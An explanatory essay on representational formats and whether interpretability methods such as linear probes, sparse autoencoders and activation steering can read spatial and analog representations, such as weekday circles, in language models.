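# Can interpretability methods read spatial and analog representations in AI models?

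## Formats of representation and the tools that read activations

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the details of that arithmetic. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and output a probability for every possible next piece of it. Their builders choose how a model learns but have much less control over what it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the effort to find out what a model has learned *interpretability*.

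Much interpretability research studies activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Researchers treat them as representations, states inside a system that are about something else, the way a road map is about roads. They usually look for content that can be named in a phrase, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge, or expressed as the answer to a yes-or-no question. But much of what a model picks up concerns position or amount, such as where a city is, what order the months come in, or which piece is on each square of a board. Whether the usual tools can read such content depends partly on how the model arranges it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this arrangement the representation's *format*, and they have argued about formats for about fifty years.

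### One set of facts in two formats

Three sentences can fully specify the layout of four towns. Birch lies 30 km east of Alder. Cedar lies 40 km north of Birch. Dunmore lies 20 km west of Cedar. Four dots on a sheet of paper, at a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres, would specify the same layout.

No sentence in the list gives the distance from Cedar to Alder. A reader with only the list has to find the two relevant sentences, notice that they describe two sides of a right-angled triangle, and calculate the square root of 30² + 40², which is 50. With the map, the reader can measure the distance between the two dots with a ruler and get five centimetres.

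The map holds no extra information, since anyone with the list can draw the map, and anyone with the map and a ruler can write the list. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, called two representations *informationally equivalent* when a reader can infer everything in each from the other. Two representations are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. The list and the map are only informationally equivalent.

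Larkin and Simon traced the difference to how each format stores information. A list puts its elements in a single sequence, so finding the relevant ones means working down it. A diagram organizes its elements by location, so facts about neighbouring things are next to each other and a search can often stay in one area. The format also affects how easily people recognize patterns. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points have the same content, but people spot a smooth curve or a peak at once in the graph and hardly at all in the table.

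How easy a representation is to use also depends on the reader. In chess, an open file is a column of empty squares running from one player's side to the other's. A player practised at following such columns sees the file at once, while a beginner who sees the same squares has to work it out. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces this idea back to the 1970s dispute over whether mental images are picture-like, and concludes that Simon's method always compares representations together with ways of using them. The map is easier to use than the list for a person with a ruler, but the list may be the only usable version for a program that can only match strings of letters. So when the reader is the next layer of a neural network, it is hard to say much about format without considering what operations that layer can perform.

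Formats also differ in what it takes to change them. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo use an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Female baboons keep track of a dominance order that ranks families and the members within each family. If a baboon's brain stored this order as sentences of the form "X outranks Y", one animal's rise would mean rewriting many of them. If it used something like a family tree, moving one entry would change all its relations with it. Likewise, moving Cedar's dot on the map of towns changes its distances to three other towns at once. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define a format by the transformations a system can carry out on whatever does the representing. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, they warn against assuming that internal formats resemble the maps and sentences people make for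 one another. A network may well have formats unlike any that people write or draw.

### Propositional, spatial and analog

A *propositional* representation is built from separable parts, like a sentence, and is true or false as a whole. For example, the parts of "Birch lies east of Alder" can be reused in other sentences, and if the sentence is true, swapping the two names makes it false. In a *spatial* representation, the relations among the parts mirror the relative positions of the things represented. In an *analog* representation, a quantity in the carrier varies in step with the quantity represented. The carrier (philosophers say "vehicle") is whatever does the representing, such as ink, a column of mercury or a list of numbers in a computer.

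A liquid thermometer is the standard example of an analog representation, because its column gets taller as the air gets hotter. On a digital display, going from 14 to 15 degrees replaces one pattern of digits with another, and the pattern "15" is not more of anything than the pattern "14". Maley makes this idea precise in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, using the function *m* that maps each temperature to a column height. The thermometer is analog if *m* preserves order, so that a higher temperature never goes with a lower column. Temperature changes smaller than the thermometer's resolution *r* may leave the column where it was, but if the column rises, the temperature it represents has risen.

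In an analog representation, the order must also be the ordinary one of more and less. Maley imagines representing 0 °C by a height of 12 cm, 1 °C by 44 cm and 2 °C by 5 cm, then defining an order of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The mapping preserves this invented order, but it is not analog because the heights do not increase with the temperatures.

Under this definition, an analog representation does not have to be smooth. A watch whose second hand jumps once a second is still analog, because a larger angle means a later time. A thermometer column that moves only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100 is also analog, but coarse, because it has 101 heights to cover infinitely many temperatures. So if a researcher finds that a model's internal states for some quantity come in separate steps, that alone is not evidence against an analog format.

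Even a yes-or-no signal can be an analog representation of the coarsest kind. Maley describes two ways of stopping a supermarket conveyor belt. One detector shines a beam across the belt and trips when groceries break it. The other measures the distance to the groceries and trips when it falls below a threshold. Both output only on or off, but an engineer could add more levels to the distance detector's output because it measures a graded magnitude, which the beam detector does not. Someone who records only on and off cannot tell the two detectors apart, which is a difficulty for any method that relies on yes-or-no questions about a network.

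A representation can have spatial *content* without having a spatial format. For example, one can write a chess position as a list of 64 entries, one for each square, such as "white rook on a1" and "white pawn on a2". The list gives the whole position, but one could shuffle its entries without losing anything, and no relation between the entries for a1 and a2 reflects the fact that those squares touch. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) took this approach to situations described in text. Its method recovers the situation from a model's internal state one proposition at a time (the chest is empty; the chest contains a key), labelling each true, false or unknown. Such a method could recover every fact about a room or a board even if the model contained nothing resembling a map.

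### When a relation between carriers represents something

On a paper map, the gap between two dots represents a distance. Do the relations between a system's states also represent relations in the world whenever the two happen to match?

Honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance. More waggles mean a greater distance, so similar dances stand for similar distances. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, calls such a family of signals *organized*. He contrasts it with Paul Revere's lanterns, where one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea, but the number had no further significance. Bees never compare two dances, though, so they don't use the difference between three waggles and five, and Shea concludes that this difference represents nothing. He keeps the term *structural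 representation* for cases in which a relation among the carriers itself represents a relation among the things they stand for. The leading biological candidate is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each most active when the animal is at one particular spot. When a rat plans a route, these cells fire in chains, and picking the shortest chain picks the shortest path. When one cell activates another in these chains, that relation represents that the two cells' places are near each other.

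Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, applies this to AI. A relation between carriers represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, an attention head compares the lists of numbers at different positions in the text by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, so the model has an operation that is sensitive to how those lists relate. Older recurrent networks compress the text so far into one running list and have no operation for comparing the lists of two words, so by Mallory's criterion the distances among those lists represent nothing.

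Maley rejects the distinction between analog and structural representation, treating the terms as two names for one type. On this view, thermometers, photographs and maps all preserve an order of magnitudes and differ only in how many dimensions they preserve it in. A grey photograph preserves left, right, up and down, and at each point also lighter and darker. Maley treats what makes something a representation, and what operations a system performs on it, as further questions. A definition that includes a mechanism rules out photographs, which are not mechanisms. Mallory has since accepted Maley's technical point that the mirroring may map many things to one carrier, as a coarse thermometer does, but keeps the distinction because one can add dimensions along which a medium varies without adding an operation that responds to them. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information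 Compression-Decompression Hubs* cites a looser definition from the psychologist Gallistel, which requires a mirrored relation but does not require the relation to carry content.

Maley and Mallory disagree less about trained networks than they seem to. A thermometer's maker decides what its column is for, but nobody decided what the numbers inside a language model are for. Maley grants that in systems people do not fully understand, including language models, researchers need independent evidence that a candidate is a representation at all, and that they have to look for it in the candidate's downstream effects. The two still disagree about cases like that of the bees. If a model reads one value at a time and never compares two, Maley would count the family of values as structural and Mallory would not. Mallory's requirement, the *exploitation criterion*, is more useful here because it specifies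 what an experiment would have to find.

Requiring that a system exploit a correspondence also guards against coincidence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that correspondences are easy to find. Borrowing a case from Shea, Williams supposes that neurons differ slightly in colour. Some way of pairing neurons with objects will make the shades mirror a relation among those objects, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relation. *Success relevance* means that the system does well at its task because the internal relation matches the outer one. A frog's brain could be sensitive to distances among its own neural states, and those distances could happen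 to match the distances among asteroids in a far galaxy, but the match would not explain how the frog catches flies. The problem is subtler for a language model. Its internal layout of colour words may resemble the space of colours people see only because word statistics resemble that space, and the model may rely only on the statistics.

### Content, arrangement, use

The interpretability literature often runs these matters together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay aimed at interpretability researchers, recommends asking separately what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing. With the exploitation criterion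 added, three questions come apart:

- *Content*: what does the model represent? (That can be an object, a property or a whole fact, and Chalmers would add the model's attitude to the fact, such as believing it.)
- *Arrangement*: in what format does the model hold it?
- *Use*: does what the model does next depend on that arrangement?

A game-playing network might store the full board position as 64 unrelated entries and compute its moves from other numbers. Whether a network stores some information, how that information is arranged, and whether the network uses it are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't settle the others.

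### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and then revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

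Each layer of a transformer reads the current activation, computes something from it, and adds the result to it. If *x* is the activation entering a layer, the activation leaving it is *x* + attention(*x*, earlier tokens) + further processing. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the further processing takes place within a single position. The running sum that passes through all the layers is called the *residual stream*. It is the natural place to look because nearly everything one layer passes to a later one travels through it.

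A *direction* is a fixed line in this space along which researchers assume some concept grows stronger or weaker. They measure how far an activation *x* lies along a direction *w* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. This sum is written *w*·*x*.

### Probes

A *linear probe* is a direction that a researcher has fitted to labelled examples. To find out whether a model's activations encode the latitude of the city it is reading about, the researcher runs the model on several thousand city names, saves the activation *x* at one layer for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is as close as possible to the true latitude. The researcher then tests the same weights on cities left out of the fitting. For a yes-or-no property, the method is the same except that a cut-off converts the result into a yes or no. To recover a board position,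 the researcher fits a set of weights for each square.

A *nonlinear probe* replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures. For example, a small network can detect whether two entries of the activation have the same sign, which no weighted sum can do. But this flexibility makes it harder to tell whether the model or the probe computed the property. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the concern that a larger probe may "learn the task", computing the property itself from information that the model never combined.

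*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) states the worry in its purest form. Processing a sentence cannot add information about, say, its grammar. If the sentence can be recovered from the activations, processing has not removed any either, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence. A strong enough probe would then do as well on the plain text. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the text and activations are informationally equivalent, and the interesting difference between them is computational, namely what the model has made easy to read. This is the best reason to prefer simple probes, since a successful linear probe shows that one weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property.

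A linear probe's success does not show that the model itself ever takes the weighted sum the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records some researchers' view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a complex one may infer features it does not. Later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could read whatever a linear probe can, but they may not use it. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first determines the next word, and the second carries a city's latitude, which every later layer multiplies by zero. A probe could read the latitude perfectly, yet changing the second number would never change the output. Real networks are messier, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role. The philosopher Harding,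 whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, accordingly counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if the system uses it.

A probe can also detect the wrong property. Williams and colleagues give probes for truth as an example. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and described the result as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training examples but not in other material. Evidence that models use what a probe detects came from a different kind of experiment, in which Marks and Tegmark changed activations along the directions their own probes had found. The models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

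A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent from the activations or encoded in a way that no weighted sum of them can recover.

### Feature dictionaries

A *feature dictionary* doesn't need labels, unlike a probe, which can find only what someone chose to label. It relies on *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents many more things than its activations have entries by giving each thing its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If only a few of those things are relevant to any one token, researchers should be able to recover the directions from the activations.

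The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on millions of saved activations. For each activation *x* it computes strengths *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, none of them negative, and uses them to rebuild the activation as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts everything to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

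The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many directions or large strengths, and the number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The directions keep a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the second term just by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. Some versions drop the second term and instead allow a fixed number of nonzero strengths. Each direction *d* is called an *atom* of the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many times more atoms than the activation has entries, with perhaps a few dozen active on a given token. To find out what an atom stands for, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for a phrase that fits them. The technique builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues date its extension to models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

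The formula doesn't encode any order or neighbourhood among the atoms, so renumbering them leaves its value unchanged. As a way of storing information, a dictionary is more like the list of sentences about the towns than the map. But the atoms are also directions in space, so one can still check whether the angles between them follow a pattern.

### Steering and patching

To learn whether a model uses a representation, one has to change it and watch the output. *Steering* adds a direction *v* to an activation *x* while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. The direction may come from a probe, from a dictionary, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, later layers respond to that direction. But a large α can move the activation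 to a value it would never reach on its own, and the model's response there may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

*Patching* replaces an activation with one that the model itself produced on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activation at "France" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Poland is" and copies the saved activation over the one at "Poland". If the answer changes from Warsaw to Paris, the saved activation carried the information the model needed to choose between the two capitals. The researcher can also copy only part of the activation, such as its component along a single direction.

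These experiments directly test use, but mostly the use of a carrier, while the exploitation criterion concerns relations between carriers. Williams makes this criticism of a well-known study by Meng and colleagues, which traced the effects of particular activations but did not test whether the model responds to relations among them. Williams considers work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities more relevant. They found that in certain layers the model adds a particular vector to the activation, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they extracted the vector and added it in other runs, it tended to turn China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. If the vector is the offset between a country's point and its capital's point, then the model computes with a relation in activation space. Williams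 calls that reading somewhat speculative and leaves open whether models respond to distance in activation space more broadly.

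## The view that linear directions are enough

The vector that turns Poland into Warsaw has a well-known precedent. In 2013 researchers reported that the step from "king" to "queen" in a language model's word vectors is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern was less consistent than it first looked. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. Still, probes, feature dictionaries and steering now all rely on the idea behind the pattern, that directions are the meaningful units of activation space. People who hold this view can accept that models contain circles and maps, but they think directions are enough to read them.

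### The hypothesis and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that an activation *x* is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each *a* is the direction for one feature, such as "is about cats", and each *z* measures how strongly that feature is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that there may be an enormous number *m* of features, but at most a small number *k* of the *z*'s are nonzero for any one text. In superposition, *m* is much larger than *n*, the number of entries in the activation. At most *n* directions can all be at right angles to each other, so some of the feature directions have to overlap.

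Weighted sums can recover features even when their directions overlap. Suppose an activation has two entries, with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy one, and a probe with weights (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so these two weighted sums recover both features exactly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a similar case to separate two claims that people often merge, that features add up linearly in the activation and that a weighted sum can recover each one.

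With more features than entries, the readings contain some error. When a cat probe *b* reads an activation, every other active feature *j* adds *z*ⱼ(*b*·*a*ⱼ) to the score. If at most *k* features are active, none stronger than 1, and each *b*·*a*ⱼ is smaller than ε/*k* in magnitude, the total error stays below ε. Garg and colleagues prove that roughly *k*² log *m* entries are enough to represent *m* features this way, and that the number can't be much lower. For a fixed *k*, the number of features an activation can hold therefore grows exponentially with its length. Allowing twice as many features to be active together roughly quadruples the entries needed. If later layers could use any decoding method, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) entries would be enough.

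Elhage and colleagues popularised the linear representation hypothesis in 2022. They expected networks to store features linearly because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. Lee and colleagues list linear directions for sentiment, gender, political leaning, truthfulness and sycophancy, and for quantities such as latitude, longitude and the release dates of books. Some linear directions also affect what the model does. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. However, the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, while the clearest directions appear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

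### Features with several dimensions

Elhage and colleagues had tied each feature to a single direction. Chris Olah, a co-author of that work, revisited the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He thought it had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, and that the second claim matters much more. On this broader reading, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity without turning it into a different feature.

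A feature can then occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the activation as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each *f* is a short list of numbers instead of a single one, and each matrix *V* places its list in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. They found the days of the week arranged in a circle in two language models. Despite the paper's title, they agree that such a circle is linear in the sense that a flat subspace of few dimensions contains it.

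Olah pictures a curved feature as a collection of rays from zero. In a circle of weekdays, moving outwards along Tuesday's ray represents Tuesday more strongly, and moving round the circle changes the day. Each ray is an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so anyone who picks a property in advance, as when training a probe, will still find a direction for it. But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and nothing singles out seven of them. Olah suggests distinguishing a real circle from seven features that merely occur near each other by checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

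The broader reading would still be wrong if features failed to add or scale. Olah expects most interpretability work to survive multidimensional features with little change, but thinks a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues found an apparent failure in GRUs, a type of recurrent network, which can store a token's position in concentric layers. If distance from the centre encodes the token's position, it can't also encode how strongly the token is present.

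### Seven weekdays and a linear probe

Suppose that some plane in a model's activation space holds the weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle. Number them from *d* = 0 for Monday to *d* = 6 for Sunday, and put day *d* at the angle 2π*d*/7, which is the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Circles in real models are less tidy, but this one is enough to work out what weighted sums can do.

A researcher who suspects that a model represents the days of the week as a ring can fit one linear probe to the cosine of each day's angle and another to the sine. For Tuesday the probes return 0.62 and 0.78, which together identify an angle of one seventh of a turn. Repeating this for every day gives seven angles, from which the researcher can draw the ring. The probes stay linear because the researcher converts their outputs to an angle afterwards.

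A yes-or-no probe can also pick out any single day. If its weights are Tuesday's point, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday 0.62, Sunday and Thursday −0.22, and Friday and Saturday −0.90, so a cut-off at 0.8 accepts only Tuesday. A probe aimed halfway between Saturday and Sunday picks out the weekend, since both days score 0.90 and no other day scores above 0.22.

Seven such day probes give each day one yes and six noes. The results would be the same if the model kept the days on seven perpendicular axes or on a ring in scrambled order, so they don't show that the days form a ring or what order they are in. The order can be recovered from the raw scores, where a day's neighbours get 0.62, and from the angles between the probes' weights, but only if a researcher thinks to check them.

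Some questions have no linear answer in this plane. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on one side of it are always consecutive. Suppose a gym opens on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. No line separates the open days from the closed ones, so a linear probe can classify at most five of the seven days correctly, even though the position in the plane determines the day.

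More dimensions can fix this. In a second plane, the days can go round three times as fast, at the angle 6π*d*/7. Their order round that circle is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, which puts the four open days side by side, so one line separates them from the other days. Olah warned against ignoring such dimensions. They may give a curve the right distances between its points, even when the curve looks clean in the few directions along which the data vary most and the rest could be mistaken for noise.

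Linear tools can read a shape once researchers know which quantities to look for, but finding those quantities can take most of the effort. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve instead of a line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Anyone who relied on the probe alone would have been wrong about how the model arranges the counts. The team's first attempts at probing and patching made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They made progress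 by using an analysis built on a feature dictionary. Similarly, researchers who studied a model of the board game Othello got good results from linear probes only after they looked for "my" and "your" pieces instead of white and black.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that discussions of linear representations conflate a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that some of the features a network uses are directions, which Smith thought was well supported, and the strong claim is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith mainly criticized the *strong feature hypothesis*, which adds to the strong claim that every direction has a meaning a person could name. Under this hypothesis, a long enough list of named directions would describe everything the model computes. Smith suspected that few researchers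 would defend it in those words, but a plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one relies on something close to it.

Even if every variable in a network is a direction, people may not be able to name them all. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so reading the passages that most activate its direction would not help much. A larger dictionary of directions may not help either. Smith imagines a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary could learn nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This would hide that the model builds each coloured shape from a colour direction and a shape direction.

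Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't explicitly represent anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a search through many continuations favored it. The program has to register its choice somewhere, but it may have no internal state that represents the reasons. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible without showing that language models have it.

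The easiest reply is to stop requiring that each direction have a nameable meaning. The counter can still be a direction even if nobody can tell what it is for by looking at examples. Smith accepts that linearity and nameability are separate claims, and has since called the linear view without nameability more defensible, though still doubtful. Olah's broader reading accommodates the circles but doesn't address tacit knowledge.

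Falling back on the weak version is also a problem, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues complain that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying it wasn't one of the "some" features. They would rather test one claim at a time, with the researcher specifying the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts, and stating whether the claim is that a weighted sum recovers the feature or that the model uses it.

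### The defence in 2025 and 2026

Use of the linear representation hypothesis has grown despite this. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 149 the year before, though many of the papers they surveyed assume the hypothesis to justify a method and don't test it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support as overwhelming, but adds that other features can contaminate the direction a researcher extracts from a limited set of examples. Researchers agree less on what exactly the evidence supports. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

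A recent defence returns to the strict reading, with one direction per feature, and derives testable predictions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sparse sums of feature directions and the features combine freely enough, no other set of directions can describe every activation exactly with fewer directions per text. Any alternative set that is smaller overall needs at least twice as many directions at once for some texts. It follows that a growing dictionary should keep the common features it has found and add rarer ones. Many researchers had expected features to keep splitting into finer ones.

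Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Principal components, an older way of extracting directions, usually shared almost none and never more than 15%. These results support the theory, but they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

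The experiments also bear on Smith's worry about catalogues. An atom for words beginning with "a" disappeared from medium-sized dictionaries, which had separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", and came back in the largest ones. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more atoms at once, the "a" atom no longer disappeared, so the splitting may come from too low a limit on active atoms rather than from the model. Smith's coloured shapes are still a problem for the uniqueness proof, which assumes that features occur in every combination and at varying strengths, because colours exclude one another. If each colour and shape also has a fixed strength, nine atoms, one for each pairing of colour and shape, describe every object exactly. They use one atom per object, while the six true features use two.

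Peng and colleagues think that circles fit their theory. For the 366 dates of the year, they found twelve atoms related to months. Using only how strongly each date activated those atoms, and ignoring the atoms' directions, they recovered the curved arrangement of the original vectors. They did the same for 374 colours, using eight colour atoms. This supports the defenders' view, because it means a list of separate atoms can preserve a ring. But the researchers chose the atoms by inspection, already knowing how a calendar is arranged.

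Uniqueness is harder to reconcile with a truly continuous circle, because atoms spaced around a ring cover it just as well after they are all rotated by ten degrees. This would be a counterexample to the theorem, except that the theorem requires any small group of atoms to point in independent directions, and three directions in one plane are never independent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) think this freedom helps to explain why dictionaries trained on the same activations often differ. They treat the linear representation hypothesis as the special case in which every curve is a single straight ray.

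## The view that curved shapes are the units

If the atoms around a ring can all rotate by ten degrees and still cover it equally well, perhaps no single atom is worth looking for. Some researchers, many of them at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, think interpretability methods should look for the whole ring. They accept that a probe can read "Tuesday" off an activation, but object that a list of such readings leaves out how the days are organized.

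Any two directions span a plane, though, so finding a plane with interesting points in it proves little. To support this view, researchers need a way to distinguish a feature that really has several dimensions from simpler features that happen to lie near each other.

### Features that do not split

Engels and colleagues supplied a test in 2024. A feature with several dimensions has a short list of numbers for each text, and over many texts these lists form a cloud of points. A feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates divide into two parts, *a* and *b*, that satisfy either of these conditions:

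- The cloud is *separable*, meaning that *a* and *b* are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The cloud is a *mixture* of pieces that don't overlap, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time.

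A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift achieves either. A continuous ring is irreducible. However the ring is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the coordinates are never independent.

Real clouds of points are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band across the cloud. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

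The mixture index barely distinguishes a ring from dots arranged in a circle. With the band width that Engels and colleagues used, the best band on a perfect continuous ring holds about 22% of the points. If the points instead form seven evenly spaced dots, one for each day of the week and all equally common, the best band holds two dots, or 29% of the points. Under the strict definition, seven exact dots would even count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them misses the other five.

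### Finding the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with ordinary feature dictionaries. A dictionary could cover a ring with very few atoms, but then several would have to be active at once for most points, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. They expected training to produce many atoms instead, each pointing at a different part of the ring and close in direction to its neighbours. The search therefore had three steps:

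1. Group the atoms by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions.
2. Rebuild the activations using only one group's atoms, ignoring any activation on which none of them is active.
3. Project the rebuilt activations onto planes in which they vary a lot, and compute the two scores.

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this gave 1,000 groups. The groups for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking mainly shows that the scores agree with human judgement. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the search also found the weekdays and the months arranged in order around circles. It found few other shapes the researchers could interpret, and they could not tell whether models contain few such shapes or the method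 misses them.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions of second and third greatest variation. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is more like a cone, as Olah's picture of rays from zero suggests.

### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has the circles, so having them is not enough to do this arithmetic.

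The researchers then changed the activation at the word for the starting day. They fitted a linear probe that maps these activations to points on a circle, and moved the activation to the point for a different day. They set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying only the top five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers left the rest of the activation unchanged when they copied those components.

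They also tried the plane that the dictionary search had found. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means that the model scored the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the dictionary's plane gave −2.01 and the fitted probe gave −2.58. When they reused both at layer 6, the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32, but the probe had almost no effect (0.03). This is some evidence that the dictionary found something more stable than the probe did.

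Finally, they found that in Mistral 7B, the activation for "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than the one for "very early on Monday" does. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time, not just the seven days.

Researchers have since contested both parts of this reading. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circles of numbers, so weekday sums may rely on ordinary addition. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring.

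### How similarity can encode distance

Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't explain why a concept should take one shape and not another. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a theory to explain this in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of possible values, with a distance between each pair. The set can be a range of years, a wheel of hues, or a single value for something that is only present or absent. When a concept is present in a text, it contributes a vector to the activation. As with Olah's rays, the vector's length represents the concept's strength and its direction represents the concept's value.

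The first assumption is that a concept's values and the directions that represent them match one to one and continuously, so the directions have the same overall form as the concept. The hues on a color wheel form a loop, and a range of years forms a curve with two ends, though either shape may bend and stretch.

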